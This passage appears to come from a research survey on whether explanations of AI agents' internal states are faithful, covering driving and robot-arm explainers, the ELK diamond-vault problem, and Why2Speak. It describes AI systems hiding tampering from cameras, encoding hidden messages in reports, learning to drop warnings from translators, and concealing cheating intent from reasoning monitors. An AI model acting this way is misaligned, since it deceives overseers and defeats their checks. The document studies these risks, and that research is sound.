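An older approach builds the connection between explanation and action into the model. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, trained a network to predict a car's acceleration and change of course from dashboard video. It divides each input into 240 regions and gives region $i$ a vector $x_i$ and a weight $\alpha_i$. The weights sum to one, and the controller receives the weighted sum

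$$y = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

Kim and colleagues froze the controller and trained a second network to produce sentences such as "the car slows down because the light is red". In one version, this network received the same weighted sums as the controller. In another, it had its own attention weights, and training penalised it for attending to different regions from the controller. A third version could attend to any region. Kim and colleagues call the third version's output "rationalizations" and the output of the other two "introspective explanations".

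People wrote the training explanations while watching the videos, so the explanations were observers' guesses about the driver's reasons. The table shows how well the generated explanations matched the human ones, and how often at least two of three judges rated the generated ones correct.

| Attention of the explaining network | Match with human reasons (CIDEr-D) | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
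| Unconstrained | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| Same as the controller's | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Its own, kept close to the controller's | 69.5 | 66.0% |

The judges rated 250 clips, so the best version beat the unconstrained one by only five clips. The two constrained versions in the table also used a controller with more concentrated attention. When all three versions used the same controller setting, their CIDEr-D scores were 62.0, 62.2 and 64.2.

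Both scores measure plausibility, and Kim and colleagues write that the constraint improves plausibility from a human perspective. The scores don't measure whether the car slowed down because of the red light, and attention gives only limited evidence about that. If a region's weight is close to zero, its vector can hardly affect the output at that moment, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that regions with high weights may have no causal effect. They cite earlier work in which removing regions without a causal effect shrank the highlighted area by about 60%.

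Attention also identifies a region but not which of its contents mattered. If a pedestrian stands beside a traffic light, attention to that region is consistent with both "because the light is red" and "because someone is crossing". To distinguish these explanations, one would have to change only the light, either in the scene or by editing the region's vector, and see whether the car still slowed down.

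### Predicting the agent's next action

Kim and colleagues hope that explanations will let people anticipate what a vehicle will do, but their judges only rated how correct the sentences were. Anticipation is something one can test directly. Show a reader the original situation $x$ and the description $d$ of the agent's latent there. Then show an altered situation $x'$ and ask what the agent will do. A second group gets the same situations without the description. The description's value is

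$$G = \text{Acc}(x, d, x') - \text{Acc}(x, x')$$

where Acc is the share of correct predictions. The situation has to change because a description such as "the arm is about to take the rim" gives away the original action. The second group is necessary because robots often do the obvious thing, and people can predict that without help.

A third group of readers should get a description written from the observations alone, since any sensible text may draw their attention to the important object. Suppose readers correctly predict 70% of the actions without a description, 78% with one based on the observations and 80% with one based on the latent. With these invented results, the translator's descriptions would be useful, but 8 of the 10 percentage points they add could be gained without access to the latent.

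This test needs no edits to the latent, so it avoids strange vectors, but a description can help readers predict an agent's behavior without naming what the agent relied on. If the arm avoids wet mugs because they shine, a reader who believes it avoids them because they are wet will usually predict correctly. The two explanations predict different behavior only in altered scenes with a dry, shiny mug, and the experimenter has to think of including such scenes.

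Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) come closest to this test in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, which studies driving models that write their reasons before planning a path. They used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist, to 66 real scenes. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether the text and the planned path were each a proper response to the hazard. In the last column, the text must also give the hazard as the reason for the manoeuvre.

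| Model | Text responds | Path responds | Both, for the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner trained for consistent reasoning | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Planner trained only to reduce path errors | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The best model's 7.6% is five of the 66 scenes, and the figure for each of the other two is three scenes. If the first planner's text and path had responded independently, both would have responded in about four scenes by chance. The last column uses a stricter criterion than both responding, but it still gives little sign that text and driving responded together. The models were not trained on generated images, which may explain some of the failures.

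In one scene with an added cyclist, the planner trained only on path errors wrote that it should slow down, then planned to speed up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. A reader who trusted either text would have made a worse prediction than one who expected the car to carry on as before. *Do What You Say* (2025) treats such mismatches between a written plan and the physical outcome as a gap in faithfulness, although a mismatch can also occur when a robot follows its plan but executes it badly.

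Agreement between text and action doesn't show that the agent acted on the text either. Foutter and colleagues show that if a policy acts through its written reasons, those reasons must be consistent with the scene, with each other and with the action. But a policy can also write consistent reasons while computing its action by another route. To rule that out, they say, one would have to overwrite "keep lane" with "turn right" and check that the car turns, which they consider impractical to use directly as a training objective.

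No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether descriptions help people predict what a robot or a world-model agent will do in altered situations. The 66 scenes would be a reasonable place to start, since each has an original and an altered version. Readers could see the original scene with the model's text, then the same road with the cyclist, and predict whether the car will brake.

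## Separate translators and agents that explain themselves

The driving models that Foutter and colleagues tested generate their own explanations, whereas an agent like the V-JEPA 2 arm needs a second model to describe its latent state. In both cases, the text depends on what the model generating it was trained or chosen to produce. The table compares four designs.

| Design | What earns a high score | What a high score leaves open |
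|---|---|---|
| Translator trained on human descriptions | Writing what a person would write about the scene | Whether the text comes from the latent |
| Translator trained to match the latent, such as a natural language autoencoder | Text from which a second model can rebuild the latent | Whether each claim is true, and whether the agent relies on it |
| Explainer that receives only behaviour | Fitting the recorded actions and convincing readers | Whether the agent acted for the stated reasons |
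| Agent trained to explain its own actions | Doing the task and giving reasons that match approved ones | Whether those reasons produced the action |

Only the second score is computed from the latent. The others depend on the text, the situation and the action, so the latent improves them only as far as it helps the writer predict what a person would say or approve.

### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an invented security system to explain what can go wrong with human labels. An AI protects a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery that the diamond's owner doesn't fully understand. The AI's world model, the "predictor", takes camera images and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted video they would approve.

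Some plans end with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a screen in front of the camera that shows an undisturbed room. The video looks fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it without representing the fake or the screen. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", a second output attached to the predictor, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can label only the cases where they are sure of the answer, so training uses simple cases in which any tampering is obvious.

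Two very different reporters fit such labels perfectly. If $z$ is the predictor's latent state and $\hat o(z)$ the video it predicts, they are roughly

$$\text{answer}_{\text{direct}} = D(z), \qquad \text{answer}_{\text{human}} = H(\hat o(z))$$

The *direct translator* $D$ converts the predictor's own variables into human concepts. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, $D$ finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* $H$ works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. After a well-hidden theft, $D$ answers "no" and $H$ answers "yes". The training set contains no such theft, so both have the same loss.

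Labelling errors favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get ten wrong, while the predictor's latent is right every time. The direct translator matches 990 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000. (With labels from a physics simulator the conflict runs the other way, since the label is true and the agent may be mistaken.)

The same thing could happen with the robot arm if a plan left the mug upright but cracked on the side facing away from the camera. A direct translator would report the crack, while a human simulator would report an intact mug. If the planner chose plans by the human simulator's reports, hiding a crack would be as good as avoiding one. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about the vault, where a human simulator would bring back the incentive to tamper with the camera.

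A system that decodes an imagined rollout into images and captions them is necessarily a human simulator, because the caption can only contain what an observer would conclude from the frames. FOREWARN generates text directly from latents, so it could in principle describe a crack hidden from the camera. But the people who wrote its training narrations were watching recordings, so they would have left the crack out too.

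### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other describes a case where it fails. They reject a method if it has even one plausible failure, however unlikely, because they want a method that still works for AI systems far more capable than people.

The first group of proposed remedies improves the training labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then write the labels. If the camera software has a hundred weaknesses, the operator knows which one the plan exploited, while an observer may not think of it. A reporter that simulates the observer would then make errors in training. A reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses, would avoid those errors but still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

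AI assistants could teach people that physics. However, training a network to predict may take less computation than any process that acquires the same knowledge and also explains it, so people might still know less than the network unless they used far more computation. The last remedy of this kind is for people to reason directly with the best predictive model. That model may have no variable for "diamond", in which case nobody would know how to use it to label where the diamond is.

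The second group keeps the labels and penalises features that a human simulator is likely to have.

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each concept | If the predictor is large enough, translating its variables is more complex than simulating a person |
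| Computation | A direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Simulating a person may be cheap on the training cases |
| Using the predictor's last results | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the final video | If a robber has already rigged the camera, what people will believe is settled before the theft is |
| Working with many different predictors | A human simulator needs only the video, so it works with almost any predictor | It can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
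| Inconsistent answers in similar cases | A human simulator reports tampering only where it is visible | It can learn to give answers that pass the consistency checks |

These counterexamples show what could happen but don't show how often it would. The first one needs a very large predictor, and Christiano and colleagues accept that with a small predictor, the human simulator may be much more complex than the direct translator. In LeWorldModel, a linear model recovered a block's position almost perfectly, so a direct translator for "the block is on the left" needs little more than one weighted sum. A model of human judgment would be far more complicated. The reporter problem therefore seems less serious for small world models and simple facts than for large models that represent things people can't check.

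The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered prizes for better ideas in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* sorts the 197 proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them. Several of the proposals resemble methods that researchers now use on agents and language models.

The most common prize-winning idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help another model, usually to guess the predictor's activations. Natural language autoencoders have nearly the same objective. The counterexample is a reporter that earns this reward by encoding hidden information in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Dingeto later found such codes in small story models.

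Another proposal was to train the reporter in simulation, where the labels are true, as Das and colleagues did with their L-shaped room. The Alignment Research Center replies that realistic simulations are very hard to build, and that a reporter might translate directly in simulation but not in the real world. A learned simulator could be more realistic, but it has no explicit record of where the objects are. Someone would first have to extract the true state from the simulator's latents, which is the original problem.

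A third proposal resembles the test that removes a claim from the latent. Researchers edit the predictor's state until the reporter changes an answer, recompute everything that depends on the edit, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. A reporter could defeat this test by monitoring one part of the state for signs of editing and giving made-up but consistent answers whenever it detects them. This is a good reason to check an edit by observing the agent's actions, which don't depend on the reporter's answers.

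### Progress since the vault

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the problem by representing the environment as a diagram of causes and effects. If the developers cannot observe a variable $Y$, their feedback $U$ cannot depend on it directly, so the diagram has no arrow from $Y$ to $U$. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

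In one of their examples, a drone sends its camera images and laser measurements to a human operator. The operator has the same data as the drone but can't interpret the laser points, so the drone may have much better estimates of the sizes and distances of nearby objects. Giving people all of an agent's sensor data therefore doesn't mean they can check its reports.

The theorem shows that no strategy that depends on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. Such a strategy might still produce one, and the theorem doesn't give the odds. It doesn't cover methods that examine the agent's internal state, such as the penalties in the table, but those have counterexamples of their own.

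Experiments suggest that a language model's knowledge can be readable even when its output is false. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) builds on the approach of Christiano and colleagues. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), Mallen and colleagues trained models for that paper to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Probes on the middle layers often recovered knowledge regardless of what the model then wrote. If robots are similar, a translator may work better on an intermediate layer than on the layer just before the action.

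Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The best way to uncover the fact was to write the beginning of a reply and let the model complete it. Methods that read the model's internals also helped, but less. The more effective method can't be used on an agent without language, because it has no reply to complete.

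In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, they ask the model for answers that would satisfy a better evaluator than any in training. In one experiment, a language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right. When the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for pointing this out and $s$ for agreeing, with $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. Afterwards, Harris and colleagues told the model that the evaluator was not suggestible at all, a level they had left out of training.

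The model then accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The first figure is an average over nine training runs, of which six worked well and three failed. The test is also easier than the vault, because part of the training rewarded honesty: whenever $s$ was below 1, the truth was rewarded more than agreement. In the vault, no label rewards a reporter for contradicting what people believe.

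The prize results had discussed a similar idea, tagging each label with the quality of its evaluator. The objection was that a model might learn how the labels were produced at each quality level and behave badly at a level that never occurred. The three failed runs don't confirm this objection, because the trained models seem to have kept the original model's habit of agreeing and learned little from the descriptions.

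### Explanations from human accounts and observed behaviour

Some explainers are openly designed to explain an agent's actions as a human would. Ehsan and colleagues (2018) asked people to think aloud while playing Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. They trained a translation network on the recordings to turn the game's state and the agent's action into a reason a player would give. They called the results "rationalizations" and asked readers how satisfying they found them, so the scores measure plausibility. A player may say "I'm waiting for a gap in the traffic", and the network can learn to write this whenever the frog stands still beside a road, even if the agent stood still for another reason.

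More recent methods give a language model a record of what the agent did. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, proceed in three steps:

1. Train a decision tree to choose the same actions as the agent.
2. For the action in question, follow the tree from its root to the chosen action, and list the conditions along the way.
3. Give this list to a language model, which writes the explanation.

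In one test by Zhang and colleagues, simulated rescuers moved through a building. Some followed a "Search" strategy and explored every room before clearing rubble, while others followed a "Rescue" strategy and cleared rubble as soon as they found it. The researchers knew the rules behind each strategy, so they could check the explanations. They included ambiguous moments, when both strategies lead to the same action. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the right strategy at those moments, with 20 cases per cell.

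| What GPT-4 receives | Rescue | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions from the decision tree | 90% | 90% |
| Examples of the agent's states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Only the current situation and action | 70% | 0% |

Without the tree, GPT-4 assumed that a rescuer was trying to rescue. These explanations do reasonably well in the Rescue column only because the assumption is correct there. The tree corrected GPT-4's account of the strategy, but GPT-4 still named the Search agent's immediate goal in only 35% of the ambiguous cases.

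Zhang and colleagues also asked 29 people to predict the agent's next move. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the tree-based explanations as with none, and about the same as with a human expert's explanations. They were fourteen times as high as with explanations based on examples of states and actions, which suggests that a misleading explanation can be worse than none. The participants predicted the next move in the same episode, so the study doesn't show whether they could predict the agent's behaviour in an altered situation.

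The participants could not reliably identify false statements. Some preferred explanations they knew did not match the agent's strategy, because the explanations could have been true of another agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee a match with the agent's actual decision process. As with the wet, shiny mugs, a decision tree could reproduce a robot arm's choices by testing for the wrong feature. The tree also needs a list of features as input, so it can't work directly from camera images.

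*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) summarises a whole policy instead of explaining single actions. A program describes each observation and action in words for 50 episodes, and GPT-4 Turbo condenses these descriptions into a summary. For six agents in small grid worlds, the summaries covered about 81% of the points that experts made after watching videos, and the experts accepted about 82% of the points in the summaries. All the experts who reviewed one summary rejected its claim that the agent "frequently checks for walls". That claim describes an internal process, which a record of movements can't establish.

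Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the written summary to a video of selected moments. But when they had to pick out the described agent from three videos, the text did not make them significantly more accurate for any of the three agents, though for one agent its readers were significantly more confident. One participant believed the text had revealed the agent's strategies and code, although the language model had received only a record of behaviour.

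Explanations based on behaviour work with any agent, need no access to its latents, and can help people predict what it will do. But they can't reveal content that has not yet affected an action. If the arm expects a mug to slip but grips it in the usual way, the record of its movements will be the same as if it expected nothing.

### Agents that write their own reasons

An *embodied chain-of-thought* policy writes out reasoning about its surroundings before it moves. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), Zawalski, Chen and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model to write a plan, the current subtask, the next movement and the positions of objects before producing the action. Other models generated the reasoning in the training data from existing robot recordings, so it reconstructs why a demonstrator might have moved that way.

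This order lets the text affect the action, as *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* found. But the policy still receives the camera image while it computes the action, so it can also choose an action from the image without using the text. The text and the action can even contradict each other, as in the driving models that wrote that they would brake and then sped up.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried to train a policy to give faithful reasons for its decisions. The policy is a language model, Qwen3-8B, that reads a written conversation between several people and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Its internal states were therefore linguistic before the experiment began, but the study is still useful here because its training method directly rewards the policy for depending on its own reasons.

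Qwen3-8B can decide immediately whether to speak, or reason in writing first. Without reasoning, the original model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, this fell to 23.2%, but the model missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%. The best version was trained to decide immediately, so it provided no written reasons to inspect. It scored 0.620, compared with 0.536 for the original model with reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights speaking and staying silent equally.

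Mendi and Bent then used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,\text{dep})$$

where dep is 1 if the model decides differently when its reasoning is cut short. They compared this with a reward for correct decisions alone. Each conversation called for one of five kinds of contribution, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept, and they checked how often the model's written reason named the right kind.

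| Training | Stated reason matches the correct one |
|---|---|
| None | 0.378 |
| Reward for correct decisions | 0.425 |
| The same, with a bonus for depending on the reasoning | 0.474 |

About half of the rise occurred without any reward for faithfulness. The remaining difference may be due to chance, because other results varied more between repeated runs with the same reward than between the two rewards. Mendi and Bent warn against reading the higher agreement as evidence of greater faithfulness. The correct reason is a fact about the conversation, so a model can learn to describe the conversation better without using that description to make its decision.

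The model could also earn the bonus regardless of what its reasoning said. Suppose silence is correct and the model stays silent after reasoning in full. Cutting the reasoning short pushes the model back towards its tendency to speak, so its decision changes and it earns 1.3 instead of 1. When Mendi and Bent replaced the missing part with neutral filler of the same length, even more decisions changed than when they cut it. The model depended heavily on having some reasoning text in the usual format, and the bonus rewarded this in the same way as dependence on the content.

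The reasoning did have some effect on the decisions, however. Before the model started to reason, a probe on its activations predicted the decision only slightly better than a probe on the conversation text (0.664 against 0.631, where 0.5 is chance). By the end of the reasoning, the activation probe scored 0.976. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning also produced decisions closer to the original ones than using filler did. Mendi and Bent call this effect modest but reliable.

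### Misreading the agent or pleasing the reader

The main argument for a separate translator is that it isn't trained on the agent's reward, so if the agent stays frozen, the translator isn't rewarded for making a bad grasp sound sensible. An engineer can also replace it, train a second one for comparison, or test it on latents from the wrong episode. Its weakness is that it has to learn from outside how the agent encodes information, and it fills gaps with its own priors, like the translator that guessed Mohammad Aziz's country from his name.

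A self-explaining agent doesn't have to decode another model's vectors, because the same network chooses the grasp and produces the text. Information that affects the grasp is therefore at least available when the network produces the text. Lampinen and colleagues' agents usually based their choices on the feature they had learned to explain. But people or other models outside the agent judge which explanations are good.

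Suppose an agent controlling a robot arm takes mugs by the rim because this is fastest, and raters give 1 point for the explanation "to avoid spilling" and 0.6 for "because it is faster". If the explanation doesn't affect the grasp, the agent scores highest by always writing about spills, which makes it a human simulator for its own behaviour. More training makes it write this more reliably, and raters can't correct the error unless they know how the agent chose its grasp.

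A separate translator can acquire the same fault if its training rewards readers' approval, but researchers can repair the translator without changing the agent. Correcting a self-explaining agent's text may also change how the agent acts, which is useful for improving it but makes it harder to find out why it acted as it did. In *Why2Speak*, asking the same model to reason made its decisions easier to inspect but also changed them.

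A separate translator seems better for inspecting an agent without language, provided tests show that it reads the agent's latent state. Training the agent to explain itself makes more sense when the explanation is meant to guide its actions. Researchers can then test whether it does by editing the explanation and checking whether the actions change.

### Training an agent against its translator

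A separate translator stays independent only as long as nobody uses its output to train the agent. Suppose engineers subtract 0.5 from the arm's reward whenever the translator writes "the mug will slip". They hope the arm will learn a safer grip, which takes longer and reduces its reward by 0.2.

Recall the invented translator that reports a slip if $s + 3u > 0.5$, while the arm grips harder when $s > 0.5$ and ignores $u$. When the arm expects a slip, $s = 1$. If training can change the encoder, the arm has a third option:

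| What training changes | Translator's reading | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0, "the mug will slip" | 0.5 |
| The arm uses a safer grip, so $s = 0$ | 0.0, no slip reported | 0.2 |
| The encoder sets $u = -0.2$ | 0.4, no slip reported | 0 |

The third option is the easiest. The arm still predicts the slip and acts on it, but the translation no longer includes the warning. A gradient passed back through the translator would produce this result quickly, because it changes the latent in whatever direction makes the warning less likely. Reinforcement learning could produce the same result more slowly by trial and error.

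Something similar has happened with written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues penalised a language model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model often still cheated but no longer stated its intention. No comparable experiment with a robot's latent states seems to exist. Mendi and Bent kept their activation probes out of the reward so that training would not optimise the measurements they used for the audit.

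Freezing the encoder blocks the third option but doesn't remove the pressure, because a planner can exploit a translator's errors without any training. Suppose one candidate plan in 1,000 is unsafe but gets the description "the mug stays upright". If a planner samples 800 plans independently, the chance that at least one of them is of this kind is

$$1 - 0.999^{800} \approx 0.55$$

A planner that ranks plans by their descriptions may then choose that plan over safe ones with less favourable descriptions. The translator can therefore be right 99.9% of the time on randomly chosen plans but much less often on the plans that the arm carries out. This is a small version of the vault problem, and it applies to any system that selects plans by their descriptions, such as FOREWARN, which chooses among six candidates.

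Training a new translator on the changed latents can undo some of the damage. As long as the arm acts on the expected slip, its latent has to encode the slip, so the new translator may find it again, but it may fail if the arm's training has made the encoding too complicated to learn. Engineers can improve their chances of detecting the slip by keeping at least one translator out of both training and planning. If that translator's output includes slips that are missing from the other's, the agent has probably learned to avoid the warning instead of the slip.
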